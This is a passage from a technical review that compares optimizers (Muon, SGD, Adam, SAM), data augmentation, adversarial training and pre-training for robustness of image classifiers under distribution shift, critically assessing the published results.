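Each pattern pairs a direction among the layer's inputs (a column of V) with a direction among its outputs (a column of U). The matching singular value, on the diagonal of Σ, is the pattern's strength. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to one and takes a step:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηUVᵀ

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two inputs, and its momentum matrix has the rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The matrix is the sum of a strong pattern, in which the two inputs rise together, and a weak one, in which one input rises as the other falls. The table compares the steps of three optimizers, with sign gradient descent used in place of Adam.

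| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.55, 0.45), (0.45, 0.55) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Sign gradient descent loses the weak pattern here because neither pattern lies along a single input. Rotating the inputs can also remove Adam's advantage on data with several useful features. Muon still balances the two patterns whatever their direction, because rotating the inputs only rotates V.

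Muon also avoids the weakness that Ma and colleagues found in Adam, which changes a network's response to patterns absent from the training images. Such patterns have a singular value of zero, and exact Muon, like SGD, leaves the network's response to them unchanged. But faint patterns have small nonzero singular values, which Muon raises to one, so it could still make a network sensitive to faint noise.

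Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations. In the version that Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, describe, X starts as M divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Muon then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each repetition turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions unchanged. In the example, the singular values start at about 0.995 and 0.0995. After five repetitions they are about 1.00 and 0.66, and after eight both are within 0.2% of 1. A much fainter pattern would still be weak after five repetitions, so the approximation limits how much Muon amplifies it. Other versions of Muon use different coefficients to make the approximation more efficient.

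Muon updates only the weight matrices of hidden layers. Training with Muon therefore requires a second optimizer, usually SGD or AdamW, for the remaining weights, such as those of the final classification layer.

### Results on corrupted images

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, for 300. They searched the same range of learning rates for every optimizer, chose the settings with the best ImageNet validation accuracy, and used them to train three seeds. Adam here means AdamW. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severity levels.

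| Network | Optimizer | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 19.75 | 24.05 | 33.51 | 34.46 | 28.49 |
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 23.15 | 27.19 | 37.15 | 37.75 | 31.85 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 24.51 | 27.05 | 37.65 | 37.56 | 32.17 |
| ViT-S | Adam | 54.52 | 42.35 | 61.19 | 58.54 | 54.12 |
| ViT-S | SGD | 47.78 | 39.09 | 55.91 | 53.75 | 49.22 |
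| ViT-S | Muon | 55.91 | 43.97 | 63.37 | 60.15 | 55.84 |

Muon has the highest average on both networks. On ViT-S it leads Adam by 1.7 points and is ahead on every group of corruptions. On ResNet-18 it leads SGD by only 0.3 points, which is close to the variation between seeds, and SGD is slightly ahead on blur and digital damage. On this evidence, a team that already trains convolutional networks with SGD would gain little from switching to Muon.

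SGD leads Adam by 3.4 points on ResNet-18 but trails it by 4.9 on ViT-S. Ma and colleagues found instead that SGD made vision transformers more robust to noise, but they compared networks with similar clean accuracy. SGD often trains transformers poorly, so the ViT-S trained with it may simply be less accurate.

### Why clean accuracy matters here

Ruan and colleagues don't list clean ImageNet accuracy alongside these results, although they must have measured it to choose their settings. Without it, readers can't calculate effective robustness.

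Suppose that ordinary models gain 1.2 points on ImageNet-C for each extra point on ImageNet. If the Muon and Adam transformers were equally accurate on clean images, Muon's whole 1.7-point lead on ImageNet-C would be a gain in effective robustness. If the Muon transformer were 1.4 points more accurate on clean images, the expected lead would be 1.7 points, so there would be no gain in effective robustness. If it were 3 points more accurate, the expected lead would be 3.6 points, and its effective robustness would be 1.9 points lower than Adam's. The corruption results are compatible with all three cases.

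The same problem affects Ruan and colleagues' language results. They added typing errors to text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word-piece better. A GPT-2 model trained with Muon had a perplexity of 37.9 on the corrupted text, against 39.7 with Adam. A model that predicts clean text better would probably predict misspelled text somewhat better too.

### Transfer to new tasks

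Ruan and colleagues also tested whether networks trained with Muon had learned features useful for other tasks. They froze each network except its last layer and trained a new last layer on each of four datasets, a method called linear probing. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Optimizer | Satellite images | Flowers | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 94.52 | 82.80 | 66.72 | 49.24 |
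| ResNet-18 | SGD | 94.73 | 84.76 | 68.67 | 52.48 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 94.86 | 85.84 | 68.93 | 52.96 |
| ViT-S | Adam | 95.58 | 84.57 | 71.58 | 44.75 |
| ViT-S | SGD | 95.46 | 84.69 | 69.22 | 40.37 |
| ViT-S | Muon | 95.80 | 85.99 | 71.86 | 46.43 |

Muon comes first in all eight comparisons, which is more persuasive than any single margin. Its lead over the runner-up is less than half a point in five of them. The largest lead is 1.7 points on cars with ViT-S, where the standard deviations are 1.0 for Muon and 2.0 for Adam.

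This kind of transfer differs from robustness because each new last layer was trained on labelled examples of the new task, whereas a classifier that moves to a second hospital usually keeps its old last layer. The results suggest that a hospital with its own labelled films might adapt a Muon-trained network slightly more successfully, but they don't show how well the network would classify those films without adaptation.

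### Larger margins in a simple model

Ruan and colleagues examined the networks' margins to explain the corruption results. A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. The paper is inconsistent about whether these margins come from corrupted or clean images, so they are uncertain evidence about robustness to corruption.

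The researchers then proved that Muon produces larger margins in a simplified problem. The problem has m groups of n classes, where one group might be dogs and include the classes beagle and golden retriever. Each class has one input with two features, a group feature of strength a and a class feature of strength b, where a is at most b. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and learns in infinitely small steps without momentum, so Adam becomes sign gradient descent.

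Because the problem is so symmetrical, two numbers describe the classifier throughout training. One is u, the strength with which it separates classes within a group, and the other is v, the strength with which it separates groups. The correct class scores higher than the others in its group by u, and higher than classes in other groups by

q = ((n − 1)u + v) / n

The training loss is

L = ln(1 + (n − 1)e^(−u) + n(m − 1)e^(−q))

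The imbalance ratio v/u measures how much the classifier favours telling groups apart over telling classes apart. It stays fixed during training for two of the optimizers:

Muon: v/u = √(1 + a²n/b²)

Adam: v/u = 1 + an/b

When the features are equally strong (a = b) and each group has nine classes, the ratio is √10 (about 3.2) for Muon and 10 for Adam. For gradient descent, the ratio also starts at 10 and then changes, but it stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small.

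Since v is larger than u, q is also larger than u. The closest competing class is therefore always in the same group, just as a beagle resembles another dog more than a truck, and the margin equals u. A classifier with a high ratio separates the groups very well, which removes most of the loss from classes in other groups. It can then reach a given total loss while separating beagles from golden retrievers rather weakly. A classifier with a lower ratio has more loss from other groups, so it needs a larger u to reach the same total. With ten groups and a loss of 0.1, the formula gives a margin of about 5.6 for Muon and 4.4 for Adam.

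A larger margin in this problem doesn't make the classifier tolerate a larger change to its input. Two classes in the same group differ only in their class features, and all three optimizers put the boundary between them exactly halfway, so the smallest change that makes the classifier mistake one for the other has length b/√2 for each optimizer. Muon's scores are further apart at equal loss, but they also change faster as the input changes, and the two effects cancel. The theorem therefore helps explain the larger margins in real networks but gives little reason to expect better accuracy on blurred or noisy images.

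### Muon in adversarial training

Yan and colleagues studied Muon as the optimizer for adversarial training. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10 and three kinds of attack, which limit the largest change to any pixel, the sum of the absolute changes, or the overall length of the change. The table gives accuracy under the combined attacks, which is the percentage of images that a network classifies correctly under all three, for networks trained on a mixture of the per-pixel and summed-change attacks. "Best" is the saved version with the highest accuracy under the per-pixel attack on a small validation set, and "last" is the final version.

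| Network | SGD, best | AdamW, best | Muon, best | SGD, last | AdamW, last | Muon, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37 | 36.53 | 39.27 | 35.07 | 32.38 | 37.83 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.74 | 37.15 | 37.89 | 31.36 | 34.99 | 37.09 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.51 | 34.65 | 39.15 | 33.26 | 34.63 | 11.10 |
| ViT-B | 29.62 | 12.02 | 27.03 | 24.80 | 13.53 | 19.15 |
| ViT-L | 32.50 | 11.23 | 28.18 | 26.64 | 10.59 | 21.64 |
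| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20.17 | 2.49 | 16.21 | 7.76 | 6.35 | 2.50 |

Among the best versions, SGD leads Muon by about one point on PreActResNet-18, the smallest network. The two are level on the smaller WideResNet, and Muon leads by 2.6 points on the larger one. SGD leads on both transformers and on ImageNet, where the test used 2,000 images. Yan and colleagues do not report the variation between seeds, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

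Muon's large advantage over AdamW is less impressive than it appears. On ViT-B, AdamW reached only 27% on clean images, so its training had largely failed. The researchers list an initial learning rate of 1.0 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which suits SGD but is normally far too high for AdamW. They don't describe a full search of settings for each optimizer, and they suspect that Muon itself needs more tuning on ImageNet.

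As training continued on WideResNet-34-20 with Muon, clean accuracy rose from 76.4% in the best version to 86.5% in the last, while accuracy under the combined attacks fell from 39.2% to 11.1%. Almost all of that loss came from the summed-change attack, even though the network had trained on it. A team choosing between the two versions by clean accuracy would have picked the one that was far easier to attack. Yan and colleagues recommend using validation accuracy under the combined attacks to decide when to stop training.

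Muon looked better when WideResNet-34-10 was trained only on per-pixel attacks. Its accuracy under that attack was 46.7%, compared with 44.1% for SGD and 42.5% for AdamW, and it also had the highest clean accuracy. But under the summed-change attack, which was not used in training, Muon scored 4.9% and SGD 8.0%. Yan and colleagues report the same per-pixel figures for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and should normally give lower accuracy, so the AutoAttack results add little confirmation.

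They also tested these networks on images altered to fool a different, ordinarily trained network. Muon scored 79.8%, SGD 76.4% and AdamW 66.6%. Each network scored between 3.3 and 3.6 points below its own accuracy on clean images, so Muon led because it was more accurate to begin with, not because it resisted the attack better.

Yan and colleagues suggest that Muon helps by limiting how far a layer can stretch its inputs. A layer's largest singular value, ‖W‖₂, measures this stretching. Each Muon step adds at most about η to it, while weight decay with strength λ shrinks it by a fraction ηλ. The two effects balance at 1/λ, so

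‖W‖₂ ≤ max(‖W₀‖₂, (1 + ε)/λ)

where W₀ is the starting matrix and ε is the error of the Newton–Schulz approximation. The researchers put this limit at about 2,200 for their settings, but the values they measured were between 1 and 55 for all three optimizers. The limit was therefore never close to affecting training. The measured values don't explain the ranking either, since AdamW had the smallest ones on PreActResNet-18 and was the least robust optimizer there.

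SAM did better than Muon in most of the same tests. When WideResNet-34-10 was adversarially trained on the mixture of attacks, SAM reached 40.6% accuracy under the combined attacks and 78.8% on clean images, while Muon reached 37.9% and 73.3%. On ViT-B, the final model trained with SAM scored 29.0% under the combined attacks, and the one trained with Muon scored 19.2%. Computing SAM's extra gradient added only about 12% to the training time in one comparison, because creating each attack already takes ten steps.

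### Combining Muon with SAM

Developers can combine SAM with Muon, as they can with SGD or Adam. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) tests the combination on ImageNet with three seeds. It also tests a spectral version of SAM, which sets the singular values of its uphill step to one, as Muon does for its downhill step.

Zhong and colleagues' results include a natural shift, ImageNet-R, which contains about 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They also report clean accuracy, which allows a comparison that the corruption results do not. The table gives both accuracies in percent. The "usual optimizer" is AdamW for ViT-S and SGD with weight decay for ResNet-50.

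| Training | ViT-S, ImageNet | ViT-S, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual optimizer | 74.26 | 32.68 | 77.35 | 36.04 |
| Muon | 74.95 | 34.35 | 77.05 | 34.92 |
| SAM, usual optimizer | 79.17 | 39.17 | 77.99 | 37.50 |
| SAM, Muon | 79.97 | 41.68 | 77.84 | 37.92 |
| Spectral SAM, usual optimizer | 78.71 | 38.13 | 77.77 | 36.75 |
| Spectral SAM, Muon | 80.23 | 42.18 | 78.55 | 38.12 |

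Without SAM, Muon beat AdamW on both new photographs and artistic renditions with ViT-S, but did worse than SGD on both with ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, Muon did worse even though it fitted the training images more closely than SGD, at 96.4% against 93.3%.

Muon changed accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R more than on ordinary photographs for both networks. Two networks are too few to fit a trend line for effective robustness, but the SAM results give a rough guide. Adding SAM to AdamW on ViT-S brought about 1.3 points on ImageNet-R for each point on ImageNet. At that rate, Muon's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet with ViT-S would predict a gain of 0.9 points on ImageNet-R, but the actual gain was 1.7. For ResNet-50, the same rate predicts a loss of 0.7 points, and the actual loss was 1.1. Muon may therefore have slightly raised effective robustness on ViT-S and slightly lowered it on ResNet-50,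 but differences this small could be noise. The search also tuned two learning rates for Muon, which may have given it more chances to find a good setting.

SAM mattered much more than Muon on ViT-S. It added 6.5 points on ImageNet-R with AdamW and 7.3 with Muon, far more than its average gain of 0.6 points on the DomainBed datasets. Spectral SAM with Muon had the highest average on both networks and both test sets. Its lead on ImageNet was clear, but Zhong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the top three methods on ImageNet-R with ViT-S. The ImageNet gain seems to depend on the spectral step. When the team gave each layer of ResNet-50 its own SAM step without equalising the singular values, Muon's ImageNet accuracy was 77.5%, lower than with ordinary SAM.

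Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, reduced the cost of the combination. Their method MuSAM takes SAM's uphill step along the current gradient, so it needs two gradients per update. A second method, MoMuSAM, uses the momentum matrix that Muon already stores:

δₜ = ρMₜ₋₁ / ‖Mₜ₋₁‖

It then needs only one gradient, measured at Wₜ₋₁ + δₜ, and its uphill direction depends less on the images in a single batch. MoMuSAM had the strongest overall results on three image datasets and one text dataset. Zhai and colleagues call their methods robust in the sense that performance changes little when a developer picks a different learning rate or SAM radius. Their main experiments use ordinary test data, so they don't show whether the networks handle unfamiliar images better.

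Artistic renditions mainly change an object's style, so they are also a poor test for shortcuts such as the chest drain. Muon's balancing might help with such a shortcut. If the drain produces a strong pattern in the gradient and the edge of the collapsed lung a weak one, a model trained with Muon would learn the two at more equal rates than one trained with SGD. But the same would apply to any other weak pattern, including a faint scanner mark that happens to correlate with the diagnosis at one hospital.

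## Do data augmentation, adversarial training and pre-training carry over better than a change of optimizer?

Data augmentation, adversarial training and pre-training often change accuracy under distribution shift by much more than a change of optimizer does, but each helps mainly with one kind of shift. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, the best optimizer Zhong and colleagues tried raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.0% to 38.1%. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 36.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 46.8% for one trained with heavy data augmentation, although the augmented network was slightly less accurate on ImageNet itself.

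### One architecture, 48 training procedures

Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50 networks on the same system with the same image preprocessing. The networks all learned from ImageNet without extra data and differ only in how they were trained. The table shows the accuracy of six of them in percent. The "modern recipe" is an improved training procedure from the software library torchvision. In the last column, an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.5/255 of its full range.

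| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | Sketches | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 76.15 | 63.14 | 41.12 | 24.09 | 18.39 |
| Modern recipe | 80.34 | 69.57 | 50.02 | 28.44 | 39.90 |
| Augmentation (DeepAugment with AugMix) | 75.80 | 63.65 | 59.53 | 32.62 | 40.40 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.59 | 62.43 | 46.91 | 29.70 | 22.47 |
| Adversarial training, limit 1/255 | 72.04 | 59.21 | 38.82 | 24.51 | 66.39 |
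| Adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 54.53 | 41.86 | 28.78 | 18.57 | 52.57 |

The table includes only one network per procedure, so it doesn't show how much results vary by chance. However, the collection has a second ordinary network that scores within 0.6 points of the first on all five tests, so differences of several points are probably real.

The six networks rank in almost the same order on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and the only two that swap places are about half a point apart. The other columns follow ImageNet accuracy less closely. The augmented network is 4.5 points behind the modern recipe on ImageNet but 9.5 points ahead on ImageNet-C. Mild adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy by 4.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by 48 points.

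The modern recipe is the only one of the five changes that improves all the scores. It gains 6.4 points on ImageNet-V2, where Recht and colleagues' slope of 1.1 would predict 4.6. But this excess of 1.8 points shrinks to 0.9 if the second ordinary network is the starting point, so the recipe adds little effective robustness on that shift. The augmented network clearly has effective robustness on corruptions and sketches, where it gained 18.4 and 8.5 points while its ImageNet accuracy fell slightly.

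Across all 48 networks, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other tests averaged 0.79. This average excludes attacked and stylized images, where there was no correlation. Gavrikov and Keuper caution against assuming that ImageNet findings apply to medical tasks such as detecting melanoma.

### Augmentation and the shifts it resembles

Data augmentation randomly alters each training image but keeps its label. If T is a random alteration, such as a small rotation or a change of brightness, training minimises the average of

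L(f(T(x)), y)

instead of L(f(x), y). A network that changes its answer when an X-ray gets darker now has a higher training loss, so the optimizer pushes it to ignore darkness. Nothing in the loss pushes it to ignore alterations that T never makes.

The methods in the table use more elaborate alterations. AugMix blends several lightly altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment runs images through an image-to-image network with randomly altered weights. Stylized training repaints photographs in the style of paintings, so an object's texture no longer indicates its class.

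Gavrikov and Keuper's results show how much the benefit of data augmentation depends on its resemblance to the test corruptions. They tested the networks on ImageNet-C and on ten further corruptions that other researchers had chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment with AugMix gained 18.4 points on ImageNet-C and 11.6 on the other set. PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar patterns, gained 11.9 on ImageNet-C and 19.8 on the other set. Both methods helped on both sets, but choosing between them by their gains on one set would mean choosing the weaker method for the other.

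Stylized training raised accuracy on stylized images from 37.1% to 91.0%, but accuracy on sketches, which also lack normal texture, rose by only 5.6 points. One proposed explanation for such gains is that the network learns to rely on shape. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers match the shape, compared with 21% of the original ResNet-50's. Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks that relied more on shape tended to be less accurate on ImageNet, and that reliance on shape did not predict robustness in general. A developer therefore can't measure it in place of testing on the relevant shifts.

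Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, tested augmentation on a shift it was not designed for. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of ordinary objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept only images that four existing models all misclassified, and people then checked that the object was recognisable, which left 4,835 images. The table compares ResNet-50 networks. Corruption error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

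| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C corruption error | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylized images | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT (noise chosen to fool the network) | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

All four methods improved on ImageNet-C, and none improved on ImageNet-D. The ImageNet-D scores are low because of how the researchers selected the images, and a difference of 1.5 points is only about 70 images. One of the four models used for the selection was itself a ResNet-50. If that affected the comparison, it should have hurt the baseline most, since the baseline's mistakes are probably the most similar to that model's, but the augmented networks still did no better.

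Training on generated images improved accuracy mostly on other generated images. Zhang, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a small ResNet on ImageNet together with generated images that existing models had classified correctly. It scored 27.9% on ImageNet-D, whose images are also generated, compared with 10.4% for a network given extra ImageNet photographs instead. It was only 1.3 points better than that network on the real photographs in ObjectNet, and 3.2 points worse on ImageNet.

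Training on some simple image alterations may improve accuracy both in-distribution and on altered images, while others lower accuracy on altered images. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 alterations in turn and tested it on 17 sets of altered images. Rotation raised average accuracy on those sets from 38.9% to 41.7%, and in-distribution accuracy from 89.1% to 93.8%. A wavy distortion lowered accuracy on the altered images by 3.5 points.

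Two details weaken the evidence for these gains. Adding altered copies doubled the training set while the number of passes through it stayed at 40, so the augmented networks also had about twice as many training steps. And the in-distribution accuracies Golpayegani and colleagues list are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they come from a single batch of 256 images. If so, rotation's gain of 4.7 points amounts to 12 more images classified correctly. PixMix is better evidence that augmentation needn't reduce accuracy, since its longer-trained version gained 1.9 points on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as well as 11.9 on ImageNet-C.

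Random blurring during training should help the chest X-ray classifier with films of patients who moved. It would not reduce the classifier's reliance on chest drains, because a blurred film of a treated patient still shows the drain.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is a form of augmentation in which the alteration depends on the network's current weaknesses. It solves a min-max problem:

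min over w of the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; w), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The inner maximisation searches for the small change δ to the image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights w to lower that worst-case loss. SAM has the same form, but its inner maximisation changes the weights instead of the image.

Finding the exact maximum is too expensive, so training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a small or zero change, PGD repeats

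δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε)

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel's change within the limit. After about ten repetitions, the optimizer updates the weights using the altered image. The choice of optimizer can still matter here, as the experiments with Muon showed, but it affects only the outer step.

Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes a series of networks with identical settings apart from the attack used in training, which makes the downside of adversarial training easy to see.

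| Limit during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.81 | 18.88 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.74 | 65.11 |
| 1/255 | 72.04 | 66.39 |
| 4/255 | 63.87 | 61.22 |
| 8/255 | 54.53 | 52.57 |

Training with a limit of 0.5/255 gives most of the protection against this attack and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. A limit of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 21.3 points and gives less protection, because the network already gets so many unaltered images wrong. That network does keep a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, 96% compared with 92% for the one trained at 1/255, which would matter more against a stronger attacker. The test attack is only an eighth as strong as the 4/255 usually used on ImageNet, so these figures don't show that any of the networks is safe from attack.

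The benefit of adversarial training carried over to some other shifts. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with perturbations of up to 1/255 raised accuracy on artistic renditions by 5.2 points but lowered it on ImageNet-C by 2.1 points. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy fell on both.

### Must adversarial robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is inherent or a fault of current methods. The theoretical case for an inherent trade-off is that some features are useful but easy to attack. Suppose each example has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, that gives the correct class 90% of the time. It also has 400 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 toward the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time.

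An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 moves that average from 0.1 to −0.1, and it is then correct only 2.3% of the time. A change of 0.2 can't reverse the strong feature's sign, so a classifier that relies on that feature alone is 90% accurate with or without the attack. In this example, the robust classifier is 7.7 points less accurate when there is no attack, and better training can't close that gap.

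The opposing argument is that ordinary images need not be like this. A change of 4/255 doesn't turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so a classifier should be able to label both the original and the altered picture correctly. The example also depends on the attacker's strength. With a limit of 0.05, the average of the weak features would still be right 84% of the time. On this view, better definitions of robustness, more data and better training could remove most of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

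*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much clean accuracy adversarially trained networks lose in practice. It compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of such networks, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages.

| Data and attack limit | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean gap to matched network (points) | Clean gap, exact matches only (points) |
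|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall length | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The largest positive gaps were 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. These are weak counterexamples, because both are small enough that differences in how researchers trained or tested the networks could explain them, and the CIFAR-10 gap disappears when only exact matches count.

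The ordinary accuracies come from published sources rather than new training runs, which could bias the gaps either way. On ImageNet, Bunzel used torchvision's original weights. In Gavrikov and Keuper's results, the modern recipe raises a ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.2 points, so the accuracy lost relative to the best ordinary training is larger than the table suggests. But about a quarter of the adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used extra data, which may have narrowed their gaps.

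Bunzel's results show how much clean accuracy adversarially trained models have lost, but not whether that loss is inherent. On ImageNet, these models' average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year in the ranking, partly because researchers switched to better architectures. A hospital considering adversarial training today should expect to lose some accuracy across all its patients' films in return for protection that matters only if someone attacks the classifier.

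### When pre-training raises effective robustness

Pre-training means training a network on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it on the task of interest. It can raise a network's accuracy well above the trend line for networks trained from scratch, but only on some shifts. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pre-trained networks with 78 trained only on ImageNet. Some of the pre-trained networks had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness was 1.8 points, although the largest pre-trained network had a billion weights and had been trained on two billion captioned images.

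Their explanation is that pre-training helps a network extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct biases in that data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose one of two input features is always zero in the fine-tuning data. Gradient descent then never changes that feature's weight, just as it left the response to an absent pattern unchanged in Ma and colleagues' three-pixel example. If the feature is nonzero at a new hospital, the classifier's response to it depends entirely on the weight set before fine-tuning. Pre-training may have given that weight a sensible value, which random initialisation would not do.

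In general, if the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace of all possible inputs, gradient descent ends at

ŵ = w* + Pw₀

The first term, w*, depends only on the fine-tuning data. In the second, w₀ is the starting weights and P keeps only their component at right angles to the subspace. Pre-training can therefore affect the result only in directions absent from the fine-tuning data. If a chest drain appears in the fine-tuning films, those data determine how much the classifier relies on it, whatever the starting weights were.

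The theorem assumes a linear model, so it is only a guide for deep networks. It also assumes gradient descent. Sign gradient descent changed the response in the three-pixel example, so Adam might overwrite some of what pre-training provided.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks by creating four shifts from ImageNet. Two introduced nothing unseen in training. In one of these, a colour tint predicted the class during training but not afterwards, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. The remaining two shifts introduced random tints or upside-down images that were absent from training. Pre-trained networks had almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts and a substantial amount on the last two.

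Natural shifts gave similar results. The researchers used a separate classifier to split sketches and artistic renditions into those that could pass for ImageNet images and those that couldn't. Effective robustness was much higher on the second group. This also fits the finding that, despite their pre-training, most CLIP-based chest X-ray models still do better on films with drains.

A developer can combine pre-training with a method that targets bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of a pre-trained model on data balanced across regions, then tested it on satellite images from later years and scored it on the region where it did worst. Pre-training and rebalancing each helped. They mostly corrected errors on different images, and the model was most robust with both.

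Removing the bias from the fine-tuning data can also work, and pre-training makes this more practical because the dataset can be small. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so networks learn to use gender to predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on just 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on the whole of CelebA. A network trained from scratch needed far more edited images to reach similar accuracy. Hair is easy to edit, though, and it would be harder to add or remove a chest drain without leaving traces that a classifier could exploit.

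### Pre-training data and the length of fine-tuning

Larger pre-training datasets generally help more, but it is less clear that variety matters. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every pass of fine-tuning. Effective robustness peaked higher in networks pre-trained on more of JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, though the benefit levelled off. The peak also rose when the pre-training dataset changed from ImageNet to a version with about 21,000 classes, and again with JFT. Those datasets differ in both size and variety, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

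In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied several properties of the pre-training data separately. They then fine-tuned the networks on wildlife photographs and tested them at new camera locations. Robustness barely changed when they used four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each, or when they drew each class from more subclasses. Pre-training on objects made networks as robust as pre-training on animals, even though the task was to identify animals. The number of pre-training images mattered most, with a clear benefit at 25,000 images and roughly none at 5,000.

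This is the better evidence about variety, because the total number of images stayed the same. But it covers only one main shift, and the type of image also mattered. Pre-training on natural-looking images produced much more robust networks than pre-training on ten times as many computer-generated fractals.

The benefit of pre-training can fade as fine-tuning continues. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Changing the learning rate, the loss function or the optimization algorithm didn't alter this pattern. They tried several ways to keep the robustness as accuracy rose, and none succeeded.

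Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would have produced a less accurate classifier on both the benchmark and the shifted data. Accuracy on the shifted data was still rising after the peak, but effective robustness fell because the accuracy predicted by the trend line rose faster.

Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such fading on the wildlife photographs. However, they measured each network's distance from the line for other pre-trained networks, while Andreassen and colleagues used the line for standard models. Both results could be correct if the two lines move closer together as accuracy rises. The results could also differ because of the shift itself, since new camera locations may require more extrapolation than ImageNet-V2 does.

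The wider literature shows a similar pattern. According to *Models Out Of Line*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, researchers had found effective robustness mainly in networks that were pruned (had some of their weights removed), trained with augmentation that imitates the test data, or pre-trained at large scale with little or no full fine-tuning.

### Small gains among self-supervised methods

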